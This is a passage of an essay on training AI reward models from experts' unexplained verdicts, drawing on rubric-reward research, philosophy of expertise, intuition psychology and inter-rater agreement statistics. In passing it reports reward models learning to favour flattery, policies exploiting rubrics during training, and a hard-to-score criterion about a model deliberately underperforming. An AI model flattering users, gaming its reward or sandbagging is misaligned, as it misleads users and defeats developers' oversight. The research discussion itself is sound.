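The experiments were limited to one family of small models and mostly one task, and GPT-4o stood in for human judges in the two-word test. They also compared two ways of using the same verdicts, and did not compare verdicts with demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues cite studies that found a similar benefit from learning a judge out of demonstrations, so verdicts are not the only source of the benefit. But a developer who learns a judge from demonstrations has to infer the standard from behaviour and guess what the other options were, whereas a verdict is already an example of judging.

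### Rules from experts and rules from cases

A rule would save the learner this inference, if experts could state the rules they follow. Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules Versus Computer Induction from Examples*, tested this on soybean diseases. At the time, developers built "expert systems", programs that gave advice using if-then rules. Developers wrote these rules by encoding experts' knowledge directly, which took a lot of time and effort. A typical soybean rule lists the symptoms and growing conditions that point to one disease.

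Michalski and Chilausky built one set of rules in this way and another by induction, in which a program worked out rules from examples of diseased plants and their diagnoses. The induced rules performed better.

One explanation is that experts on plant diseases are better at diagnosing a plant than at describing how they do it. Another is that the developers lost something when they translated the experts' knowledge into the program's format. The result is consistent with both. It doesn't show that good judgement can't be put into rules at all, a claim the next section examines, because the program's output was itself a set of rules that a person could read and correct. Diagnoses are also unusual verdicts because, unlike an editor's preferences, they are correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks.

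Researchers now apply the same idea to preferences. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods, including *Inverse Constitutional AI* and *Auto-Rubric* (both 2025), that recover written principles or rubrics from collections of verdicts or from reward models trained on them. These methods turn thousands of unexplained choices into a short text that people can inspect.

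A written rule inferred from a judge's choices describes what correlates with them, which may not be what the judge had in mind. If an editor dislikes vague writing, and vague drafts happen to be long, "prefer the shorter version" may predict the editor's verdicts very well. The rule is easy to question when it is written down, but a reward model could learn the same preference for short drafts without anyone noticing.

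### Instructions, rubrics and verdicts

Language models can now apply rules that earlier programs could not, such as "the summary must not claim anything that the article does not support". A developer might therefore skip the verdicts and give a model the instructions that the human judges received.

Gehrmann used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries in several languages. He gave various language models the annotators' own instructions and asked whether each summary was attributable to its article. The models' scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.59 for a model that other researchers had trained on human judgements.

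The instructed models gave the same answer as the human annotators 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (73%). Two of the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, which suggests that they read the instructions more uniformly than people did. The trained model may have done better partly by learning the annotators' habits, and Gehrmann mentions quirks in the annotations as a possible explanation. Whether those habits are worth learning depends on how good the annotators were, which can't be judged from the instructions.

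Rubrics make the instructions more detailed. In the approach popularized by *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025), a language model scores each output against a list of criteria, and a weighted sum of the scores becomes the reward. A rubric for the editor's paragraph might give 3 points for accuracy, 2 for a clear main point and 1 for no needless adverbs. Gaebler and colleagues note that people usually set these weights by hand, and that a policy can learn to exploit such rubrics during training.

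A rubric can cover rare cases that verdicts miss. An editor might compare 1,000 pairs of ordinary paragraphs without meeting a libel, and a learner would not learn from these verdicts how serious a libel is. A learner given the rule "never print a libel" can apply it the first time one appears.

The weights are harder to write down. Most editors would agree that accuracy matters more than brevity, but few could say whether it matters three times as much or five. A developer can estimate the ratio from their verdicts. Suppose draft A scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, while draft B scores 3 and 4. An editor who picks A has shown that one point of accuracy is worth more to them than three points of brevity. If the same editor later picks a draft that is five points better on brevity over one that is a point more accurate, the weight on accuracy must lie between three and five times the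 weight on brevity. Real verdicts are less consistent, so a developer would fit the weights to many of them.

### Written criteria with fitted weights

To combine the two sources, Gaebler and colleagues started from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a long document that describes how the models should behave. A language model divided it into 329 criteria, each with a definition and a scoring scale, and the researchers refined them over several rounds. Three smaller language models then scored and ranked responses to a range of prompts. The researchers fitted the weights so that the weighted sums would reproduce these rankings.

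The researchers had the language models they were going to train produce the rankings, using the constitution as a guide. The experiments therefore show how the method works, but not how well it would capture a human expert's judgement.

The researchers had to rework principles to turn them into criteria that could be scored. "Do not flatter the user" can't be scored from one response, because praise may be deserved. The scoring model therefore resubmits the question without the user's opinion and checks whether the assessment changes. The researchers dropped some criteria that nobody could score, such as whether a model is deliberately performing below its ability, because one response doesn't show what that ability is. They used only 89 of the 329 criteria in their experiments, mostly because scores on the others rarely differed between responses, and rankings can't reveal the weight of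 a criterion on which every response scores the same.

The main gain is that developers can see the weights and change them. For Gemma 3 12B, one of the three models, the fitted weight on flattery was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages flattery. This would have been hard to find in a conventional reward model, but here the researchers could see it in the list of weights and turn it into a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate a piece of writing that the user claimed either to like or to dislike. As the penalty increased, the gap between the two ratings shrank considerably in all three models. It also shrank for a type of text that the researchers had left out of the training.

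Developers can also change priorities without collecting new verdicts. When the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful but also more harmful, because some requests were for harmful things. The method makes this trade-off clear, but people must still decide how far to raise the weight.

Gaebler and colleagues also compared a rubric of written criteria with an ordinary reward model, using verdicts they had deliberately corrupted. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They altered a growing share of the verdicts to favour the stereotypical choice, fitted both the reward model and the rubric to these verdicts, and used each to select responses for training. As the corruption increased, policies trained with the reward model became more biased and carried the bias over to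 film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric changed little.

The rubric resisted the bias because its fitted weights had almost no way to favour the stereotype. It had a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender a job suited. This test suited the rubric, since the ordinary reward model could learn only a mistake from the altered verdicts.

The same restriction would apply to good judgement. Suppose the editor cares about the rhythm of a paragraph, but the list has no criterion for rhythm. The fitting procedure has to explain the editor's choices with the criteria it has. If the paragraphs with good rhythm also tend to have short sentences, the weight on short sentences will go up, and a policy trained on the result may write monotonous strings of short sentences that the editor would hate. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that they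 can't directly control behaviour left out of the rubric, and that training may push a policy towards it. They chose the best responses from a fixed pool and trained the models to imitate them, which exploits a rubric's weaknesses less than reinforcement learning would.

The system that Gu and colleagues built for research ideas avoids this particular loss. Its written criteria only adjust the researcher's predicted mark, so a taste that nobody has put into words can still affect the mark. An unstated prejudice can also affect it, and there is no list of weights where someone could find that prejudice.

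## When does a judgement without reasons deserve trust?

A developer who trains a system on an editor's unexplained verdicts needs some reason to expect that they reflect good taste more than prejudice. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a judge who can't explain a judgement deserves less trust. Psychologists have asked the narrower question of where experience makes people good judges.

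### What experience adds

Aristotle trusted experienced people because practical decisions depend on particular facts. Before anyone can apply a rule such as "don't press a grieving patient for details", they have to see that this patient is grieving. He compares this to seeing that a figure is a triangle, which we do without further argument. People acquire this ability slowly. He says the young can become good mathematicians, but nobody expects practical wisdom from them, because particulars become familiar only through long experience.

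Aristotle did not think that experience was enough. A wicked person is mistaken about which goals are worth pursuing, and a merely clever person can find the way to a bad goal as easily as to a good one. Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that good habits give people the right ends, while experience (*empeiria*) lets them recognise those ends in actual circumstances and find a way to achieve them. One of her examples is Aristotle's contrast between professional soldiers, who have the experience but lack the good habits, and citizen soldiers, who have the habits but lack the experience.

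A salesman with thirty years' experience may see at once which of two replies will make a customer buy. Even if his verdicts are accurate and consistent, a system trained on them would learn to pressure people. Experience makes him a good judge of what sells, but a developer also has to ask whether the system should aim to sell.

Aristotle distinguishes good deliberation, which involves reasoning and may take a long time, from skill in guessing, which is quick and involves no reasoning. He also denies that someone has deliberated well if they reach the right action through a false premise. His wise person has reasons, even when those reasons fall short of proof, so he was not recommending snap judgements. But a set of training labels doesn't show whether a judgement was carefully considered or a lucky guess.

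### Why a good judge may have no rule to give

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, takes Aristotle's position further and argues that nobody could write down everything a good person knows about how to act. He starts with a kind person, who notices when a situation calls for kindness, which usually means paying attention to people's feelings. But sometimes an action that one person has a right to will upset another, and the right matters more. Someone who only spared people's feelings would get this case wrong. To be reliably kind, a person must therefore also be sensitive to fairness, and by the same argument to everything else that can matter in a situation.

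He concludes that no set of rules is enough. People will eventually meet a case where applying their rules mechanically seems wrong, however carefully they wrote them. This can happen even if they haven't changed their minds, because the rules never fully expressed what they thought.

McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that a judge without a rule has no fixed standard and merely reacts to each case. A man who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the ordinary rule, and so does his remark that he is adding 2 each time. People are right to be confident that their neighbours won't do this, but on McDowell's account that confidence comes from a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and no formula guarantees it. If even arithmetic depends on this shared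 sense, depending on it can't disqualify moral judgement.

The argument removes one reason for distrusting an expert who gives no reasons, but it doesn't show that any particular expert should be trusted. McDowell's kind person gets things right by definition, whereas a real expert might not. He observes that people who run out of arguments fall back on saying "But don't you see?", and two experts who disagree can both say it with complete conviction. He adds that there is often more to say, since a skilful description of the case may persuade the other person, although it can't compel agreement as a proof does.

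McDowell's account of learning also raises a doubt about machines. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears a little about why, and then handles new cases without help. McDowell finds this remarkable, and explains it by the human nature and ways of life that pupil and teacher share. A reward model receives the cases without the explanation, and it isn't human. Training on a vast amount of human writing may give it a similar sense of which cases are alike, but a developer can't assume so. Many ways of continuing would fit the 2,000 marks that one researcher gave in Gu and colleagues' study, just as the strange continuation fits the numbers up to 1000.

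McDowell also questions whether good judgement consists of weighing one consideration against another. He argues that when a brave person stays to help, the danger stops counting as a reason to leave, rather than being outweighed. He calls this "silencing". A rubric with fixed weights can't represent it. If the rubric gives a point for wit, it gives that point even to a witty reply to someone who is thinking of suicide, where a good judge would give the wit no credit. A developer could let the weights vary with the situation, but then something has to recognise the situation, and McDowell says nobody can fully write down how to do that.

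### Skills and knacks

The classic case against unexplained judgement comes from Plato. In one of his dialogues, Socrates calls cookery a knack rather than an art, because the cook has only learned from habit what people enjoy, while medicine can explain the nature of its remedies and the cause of their effects. He adds that cookery aims at pleasure, not at what is good for the body. He says a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook before a jury of children over who knew more about wholesome food.

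These are separate charges, and a judge may be guilty of only one. The salesman might be able to explain exactly why his replies work, so only the second charge applies to him. Only the first applies to an experienced nurse who can't say why a patient worries her. The two are most serious together, because a cook who doesn't know why a dish pleases people can't tell when it will also make them ill.

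The philosopher Julia Annas defends a modern version of the first charge. She compares virtue to a practical skill and distinguishes both from a knack, because skilled people can give reasons for what they do. A learner needs those reasons to understand the skill and adapt it rather than just copy it.

John Stuart Mill described an English dyer who seems to be a counterexample. A Scottish manufacturer hired the dyer, at high wages, to teach his workmen to make the fine colours the dyer was famous for. The workmen weighed their ingredients, but the dyer measured his by the handful. The manufacturer asked him to convert his handfuls into weights so that others could learn the method. He couldn't, so he was unable to pass on his skill to anyone.

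Nobody had reason to doubt his skill, because anyone could look at the cloth. His silence mattered only when he had to teach, as an expert does when their verdicts train a system. Still, he could have let the workmen try their own mixtures and told them which colours were good, though they might have spoiled a lot of cloth. A policy trained on verdicts learns in the same way.

Alongside the dyer, Mill cites advice that Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, gave to a new colonial governor. The governor had good sense but no legal training, and he had to preside over a court. Mansfield told him to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. Mill explains that the governor drew on past experience without forming general principles, so any reason he gave would have been thought of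 afterwards. A later section considers how far this is true of experts in general.

The governor's judgement is much harder to trust than the dyer's, because people can't see that a ruling is just the way they can see that a colour is fine, and the losing party will probably disagree with it. Mansfield thought the rulings would probably be right because he already thought well of the man's judgement. Someone who didn't know the governor would have had no basis for trusting the rulings, and Mansfield's advice to withhold his reasons also kept them from finding fault with those reasons.

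### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume asks how one person's taste can be better than another's if beauty isn't a quality of the objects themselves. He answers that some people are better judges. A good critic has sound sense, notices fine detail, has practised, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice. Few people meet all these conditions, and Hume says the joint verdict of those who do is the true standard of taste.

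Hume illustrates attention to detail with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large barrel. The first calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the second calls it good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume insists that the men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, but that they would have found it harder to convince the others.

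Each man gave a verdict and also named the taste he noticed. If both had only approved the wine, there would have been no sign that either had noticed more than an ordinary drinker, who might have approved it too.

Some of Hume's advice could apply directly to collecting verdicts. He says that a mixture of small ingredients tests a palate better than strong flavours do. Similarly, a developer choosing between two editors could show them two drafts that are identical except for a small fault in one, such as a figure that contradicts an earlier one. Asking them to tell a polished essay from gibberish would reveal little about which editor is better. Hume also thinks that a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses judgement on a first reading, so a critic should go through an important work more than once. Paying people for each verdict rewards them for reading quickly and only once.

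Hume saw that his standard is only useful if people can tell good critics from pretenders. He replies that whether someone has good sense and is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do about other facts. That is true, but a person with poor taste may not be able to tell whether a critic notices fine detail. Hume's other evidence is lasting admiration, which takes too long to establish to help a developer who needs labels. His example is Homer, who still had admirers after two thousand years, in countries with different governments and religions.

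He also accepts that some disagreements involve no mistake. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. Trusting a judge of taste can therefore mean trusting them to notice what is in a work, without assuming that every qualified judge would like it equally.

### Choosing an expert who offers no arguments

Goldman (2001) writes in *Experts* that Plato asked whether someone without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman studies a version in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to choose between them. Some philosophers hold that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. This principle doesn't help the novice, who can't believe both experts.

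The novice can still learn something about the experts themselves. In one of his examples, a man in a parked car with his eyes closed hears somebody describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He doesn't need to know anything about the cars to change his mind. Similarly, a developer can find out whether a judge opened the document before rating it.

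Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. They are less helpful when the experts give only verdicts.

| Evidence | What remains when experts give only verdicts |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Nothing |
| Agreement from other experts | The numbers on each side, but not whether the experts agree for the same reason |
| Appraisals by other experts, including qualifications | All of it, though it is only as good as the field that does the appraising |
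| The experts' interests and biases | Known interests, such as who pays them, but no arguments in which to look for bias |
| Their past record | All of it, provided somebody can check whether past verdicts were right |

Even a novice who can't follow experts' arguments can learn something from hearing them. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the novice has some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that a well-coached speaker can also appear to know more. A novice who sees only verdicts therefore loses some useful evidence but also avoids being misled by a good performance.

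Agreement can mislead too. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. The agreement of a thousand followers is no extra evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed either way. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, that opinions should be discounted when they are not independent. One reason for caution is that the followers may have chosen their leader because he had often been right, in which case their number is some evidence of a good record. A developer should still trust agreement among five reviewers trained by the same professor less than agreement among five trained separately.

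When a verdict can later prove right or wrong, the expert's track record is the most direct evidence of whether to trust it. Goldman distinguishes claims that only specialists can assess from claims that an outsider can check, either immediately or later. A novice can't assess a doctor's theory of a disease but can see whether the patient recovers. This works for verdicts that predict something, but an editor who prefers draft B hasn't predicted anything in particular. Sales figures would test a different claim from the editor's judgement that B is better.

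Some philosophers doubt that these tests solve the novice's problem, because applying them well takes expertise, such as knowing which qualifications matter or whether an expert's record on easy cases predicts how they will do on a hard one. A developer who knows nothing about psychiatry may need a psychiatrist's help to choose psychiatrists.

Goldman's definition of an expert also suits some fields better than others. His expert has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can answer new questions correctly. The definition is clear enough in medicine, but in matters of taste it applies only to claims that can be true or false, such as the claim that a draft contradicts itself. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. They warn against relying on reputation or on how well someone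 reasons, because an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars without predicting anything correctly.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to settle when an expert's intuition is reliable. They came from opposing traditions. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that showed flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied people who used it well, such as fire crew commanders. They expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed.

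In his early research, Klein found that commanders at a fire usually thought of only one plan, though he had guessed they would compare two. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, a plan came to mind, and they imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it wouldn't, they changed it or moved on to the next plan. Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something from memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

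Two conditions follow from this definition.

1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that go along with what the expert is trying to judge.
2. The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through practice and good feedback.

Neither condition requires the expert to explain anything. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers then questioned them closely about particular infants and identified a range of cues. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had a knack by Plato's first charge, but the blood tests showed that they were right.

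Kahneman and Klein say that valid cues must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert doesn't know what they are. This partly supports Plato, because somebody should eventually be able to explain a real skill. It contradicts McDowell less than it seems to, because a researcher might list every cue the nurses use without finding a formula that combines them correctly for every infant.

A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players lose many hands that they play well, but good play wins more often over time, so players can learn what good play is. Stock prices lack this regularity, because if public information could predict how a particular share would do, traders would already have used it and the price would reflect it. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust a fire commander's feeling that a building will collapse more than a trader's feeling about a share. They are similarly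 sceptical of long-term political forecasts, because the well-educated, experienced forecasters Philip Tetlock studied did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, a physician often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and many of them did fall ill. But he hadn't washed his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself, and more experience would only have made him more confident in his hunches.

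An expert's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein explain that people often feel sure because their information fits together well, even if it is poor. An intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that comes from a misleading rule of thumb. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. A developer who gives extra weight to experts' most confident verdicts may therefore be giving extra weight to mistakes.

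An expert can also meet the conditions for one part of a job and fail them for another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A job title is therefore too coarse a guide to which judgements deserve trust. A verdict on a whole piece of work may combine parts the expert judges well with parts they judge badly.

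### Experts against formulas

Experienced judges can also be better than beginners but worse than a simple calculation. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included academic success and violence. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information that the clinicians had.

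Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians' neglect of *base rates*, the frequency of an outcome among similar people. Suppose 5 of 100 patients become violent. A clinician who judges each patient only on how alarming they seem might predict violence from 20 of them, and at least 15 of those predictions would be wrong. A formula that includes the base rate would predict violence only on much stronger evidence.

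Inconsistency is another cause. People often reach different conclusions about the same case on different occasions, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same information. This is also why a statistical model of a judge sometimes outperforms the judge (discussed in a later section).

Klein's and Kahneman's traditions had used different standards for expertise. Klein's colleagues usually identified experts by asking their peers, and then compared other people with the best of those experts. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition preferred to compare experts with the best a model could do with the same information. A clinician whose peers consider them an expert can still do worse than the model. Some clinicians may not even do better than beginners. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at diagnosis.

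Meehl's comparison needs a recorded outcome, such as whether a patient became violent. A developer who has such records may do better to train on them than on an expert's predictions. Without them, nobody can run the comparison, and Meehl's findings are not evidence for or against the expert's judgement. The studies also tested forecasts of what people would do, and a psychologist who forecasts violence badly might still be good at telling whether a chatbot has misunderstood a patient.

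### Four kinds of verdict

Judgements of chess moves easily meet both conditions. The rules never change, every game has a result, and players can go back over their mistakes. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, so a master who glances at a move and calls it bad usually deserves to be believed. But this trust may not extend to unfamiliar positions. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which chess masters who briefly saw a board could recall it better than novices if the position was one that occurs in real games, but had no advantage if the pieces were placed randomly. The experiment tested memory rather than judgement, but it suggests that masters rely on familiar patterns. A program that learns by trial and error will often produce positions that no sensible player would reach, where a master's first impression may be much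 less reliable. Developers of chess programs also have little need for a master's judgement, because they can let the program finish the game and see who wins.

Other experts may have the same difficulty with unfamiliar material. Their experience is with people's work, and a model in training may make mistakes that people seldom make. An editor who has learned that fluent prose usually comes from a careful writer would need to relearn what fluency indicates when every draft is fluent.

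Reading medical scans meets the first condition for many diseases, because these diseases leave visible signs in the image. The image also doesn't change while the expert studies it, and a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein draw on, found that experts do better under that condition. The review listed photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise, but it put physicians on both its good and its bad lists.

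Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, even though everything on it was true, probably because they already tended to look at the features that mattered. A developer who required such experts to work through a checklist before each verdict could make the verdicts worse.

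The main weakness of judgements about scans is that radiologists don't always find out whether they were right. A radiologist who reports a suspicious shadow may hear the result of the biopsy, but one who passes a scan as normal may never learn that the patient had a tumour, especially if another hospital finds it a year later. Verdicts on common conditions deserve considerable trust when they come from radiologists who routinely learn what happened to their patients, but verdicts on rare conditions deserve less because nobody has seen enough cases.

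Replies to people in a mental health crisis are much harder to judge. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists are both on Shanteau's list of professions that performed poorly. Suicide is rare even among people in distress, and it has many causes besides one conversation, so the cues to which reply will help are probably weak. Feedback is even worse, because a psychiatrist who reads a chatbot's reply in a file won't find out what happened to the person who received it, and nobody can find out what would have happened after a different reply. In clinical practice too, if a doctor admits a patient to hospital and the patient survives, the doctor can't tell whether the admission saved the patient or the patient was never in danger.

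That is a reason to distrust a psychiatrist's prediction about which of two gentle, sensible replies will do more good, but not every verdict they give. A psychiatrist can tell, without predicting the outcome, that a reply recommends a dangerous dose or overlooks a plain statement of intent. Psychiatrists also know what their profession permits a clinician to say, so their training equips them to judge whether a reply is "unsafe" when that means breaking those standards. Developers need to decide which of these questions they are asking, because a pass or fail without reasons could answer any of them.

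Judgements of a research idea's promise mostly fail both conditions. An idea's success depends on who carries it out, what else they discover on the way and what other researchers publish first. Results can take years, and by then whoever judged the idea may have forgotten the verdict. Much of the feedback never comes, because ideas that get a low mark usually don't get tried. A supervisor who steers students away from a certain kind of project will see few successes of that kind, and may take this as proof of having been right. A PhD researcher has had time to take only a few projects from idea to result.

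Here too, part of the judgement deserves more trust than the whole. Researchers get quick and frequent feedback on whether somebody has already published an idea, and fairly quick feedback on whether an experiment is too big for their equipment. The researchers in Gu and colleagues' study could draw on that experience when they marked an idea down as old or impractical. Their marks also reflected which ideas they found exciting. Their excitement is enough for a system meant to suit one researcher's taste, but a funding body that wants to know which ideas will succeed has much less reason to rely on it.

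## How can verdicts be checked without reasons, and what if the experts disagree?

Developers who have only verdicts can't look for mistakes in the reasoning, but they can still test the verdicts. They can give a judge the same item twice, compare several judges on the same items, include items with known answers, or wait and check the verdicts against what happens.

### Four checks

Giving judges the same items twice shows how consistent they are. Suppose an editor chooses between the same pairs of drafts in March and again in June, and makes the same choice for 80% of the pairs. If the editor has a settled preference about each pair but departs from it at random, about 11% of the verdicts are departures. A reward model that had learned the settled preferences perfectly would then match about 89% of the editor's verdicts, and a developer has no reason to expect more. The three-month gap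 makes the editor less likely to remember the first choices and simply repeat them.

Developers can also reverse the order of the two drafts when they show a pair again. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of chatbot replies from a commercial vendor's annotators, who preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Repeating some pairs in reverse order would show which explanation is right.

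A judge can pass this test and still be wrong, since prejudices are often consistent. Comparing judges reveals one person's quirks, but not the mistakes they all make.

Planted items can catch those too. For example, a developer might add a reply recommending a dangerous dose to the replies a psychiatrist is judging. The developer has to know the right answer, so planted items tend to be easy, and passing them may show only that the judge was paying attention. A handful of planted items also gives only a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy. A judge who gets 18 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 70% to 97%.

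Developers can check verdicts that predict something against outcomes, but they often see outcomes only for the items that the judge approved. A funding body could find out how low-rated ideas turn out by supporting a few at random, though it would have to explain this to whoever provides the money.

### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing judges is usually the cheapest check, and most published figures come from it. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who answered at random would sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

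kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two psychiatrists mark replies "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 80% of them. If each uses the two answers equally often, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is a respectable (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each marks 90% of the replies "safe", chance would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. The psychiatrists then never mark the same reply "unsafe", although which replies are unsafe is what a developer most needs to know.

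Agreement can also say something about accuracy. If two judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 80% then means that each is right about 89% of the time. (The equation has another solution, 11%, which applies to judges who do worse than chance.)

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when experts share an error. Suppose both psychiatrists learned the same mistaken rule, and it gives them the same wrong answer on 25 of 100 replies. They are both right on another 55 and disagree on the last 20, where each is right ten times. They still agree on 80% of the replies, but each is right on only 65%. A developer couldn't distinguish this from a case without a shared error by looking at the verdicts alone, and would need planted items or outcomes to find out.

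For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between the judges and inconsistency:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between judges + remaining variance)

Suppose one judge scores three replies 5, 4 and 3, and another scores them 3, 2 and 1. The judges rank the replies identically, but the second is two points stricter on each. The variance between replies is 1, the variance between judges is 2, and there is no residual variance, so the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. Other versions of the measure exclude constant differences in strictness and would give 1 here.

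The choice of version therefore depends on how the developer will use the ratings. Strictness does no harm if the developer only compares ratings by the same judge, because the two points cancel out. But it does a lot of harm if one judge rates some replies, the other rates the rest, and the developer pools the ratings.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well experts agree when mistakes could be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 replies on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

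The psychiatrists used the same rubric, which described every point on each five-point scale. They first spent 90 minutes going through it together, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. They then worked alone and gave 8,640 ratings in total.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one psychiatrist | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
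| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |

By a common convention, a figure below 0.40 is poor, and every figure for a single psychiatrist is below that. With all the factors pooled, the figure is 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflects differences between the replies.

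Averaging more raters would raise these numbers. The standard formula implies that reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists for the pooled ratings and 32 for boundaries. Another panel of the same size, drawn from the same population, would then give much the same average marks, but those marks could still be wrong.

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on replies about suicide, with an average deviation of 0.598 points, and self-harm, with 0.566. In their breakdown, however, replies that might reinforce hallucinations were marginally higher, at 0.602. Replies about ADHD had the lowest average, 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

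The correlations are poor even though these deviations are small. One likely reason is that the replies were fairly similar in quality, since the psychiatrists' average ratings ranged from 3.64 to 4.19. When replies differ little, even small disagreements between raters can outweigh the differences between replies. Kappa falls for a similar reason when nearly every reply is rated "safe". Adding some terrible replies would have raised the correlations without improving anyone's judgement. But a developer training a competent model needs verdicts on replies that are this close in quality, so the low correlations are still a reason for caution.

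### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

When psychiatrists A and C disagreed, A usually gave the higher mark. A's mark was higher in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. They differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

Interviews after the rating explained this. C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The three also described different overall priorities. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C put cultural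 context first, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree because they have different, reasonable clinical outlooks, and that more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement. The evidence is strong on boundaries, where C applied a definite standard almost without exception. It is weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have rated the same reply differently a second time. They also gave their explanations afterwards, when the researchers asked them to describe their own approach.

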